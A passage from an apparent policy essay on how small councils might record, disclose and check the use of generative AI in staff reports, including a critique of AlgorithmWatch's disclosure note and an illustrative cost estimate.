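The story shows how the procedure should work but does not test whether it does. Officials in a hurry could fill in the record afterwards with whatever the checker wants to read. Helming and Marsh call approval without meaningful review "rubber-stamping" and suggest returning any work that lacks a minimal trace of the prompts, checks and changes. AlgorithmWatch itself had earlier asked whether documentation changes behaviour or merely creates paperwork. It was even more doubtful about labels, which it said are "not a safeguard" if all readers can do with them is be aware.

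AlgorithmWatch added a note on its own use of AI to the April 2026 article in which it raised these doubts. Michele Loi used generative AI for research, developing arguments and writing, and in the chatbot tests. Oliver Marsh used it only at the end, to look for problems and omissions. The two discussed the framing extensively, and Marsh made the final decision when they disagreed.

This note is much better than a bare notice, because readers learn who used AI at which stage and who made the final decisions about the framing. It omits which arguments AI suggested, which ones the authors rejected and where to find the prompts, though it refers readers to papers by Loi for more detail. The note therefore includes only part of what Helming and Marsh would ask of officials two months later. Two specialists writing about this problem disclosed only that much, so a busy planner will probably disclose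 less unless the city's template includes specific questions.

### The cost for a small council

A rough calculation suggests that the extra work would be noticeable but manageable. Suppose a small council holds 24 meetings a year with six staff reports at each, and AI helps with the framework of half of them. If the record for each report takes 30 minutes and the check another 10, the 72 reports will require 48 hours a year. Hutt City Council estimates that AI saves an employee 38 minutes a day, which is about 139 hours over 220 working days. The records and checks for the whole council would therefore take roughly a third of the time that one employee saves. The workload figures are invented, and Hutt's estimate may not hold elsewhere.

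The council could reduce it further by requiring the full notice only when AI helps with the problem definition, the options, the criteria or the recommendation. Eureka's distinction between framework and grammar already provides a workable threshold. If staff set the framework and AI filled it in, a list of the sections would be enough. Spelling corrections would need no notice. Staff would also have to keep personal data out of their prompts, as Eureka requires, or someone would have to remove it before releasing the file.

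Finding a second person to check the record may be harder than finding the time. In a town with one planner, the clerk could confirm that the prompts are in the file and that the notice matches them, but might not know whether 4 storeys would be profitable. Two neighbouring towns could check each other's records for the few reports that matter most. A town that cannot arrange this could publish the prompts with the agenda, several days before the vote. On a contested item like the station, residents' groups on both sides would have good reason to read them.
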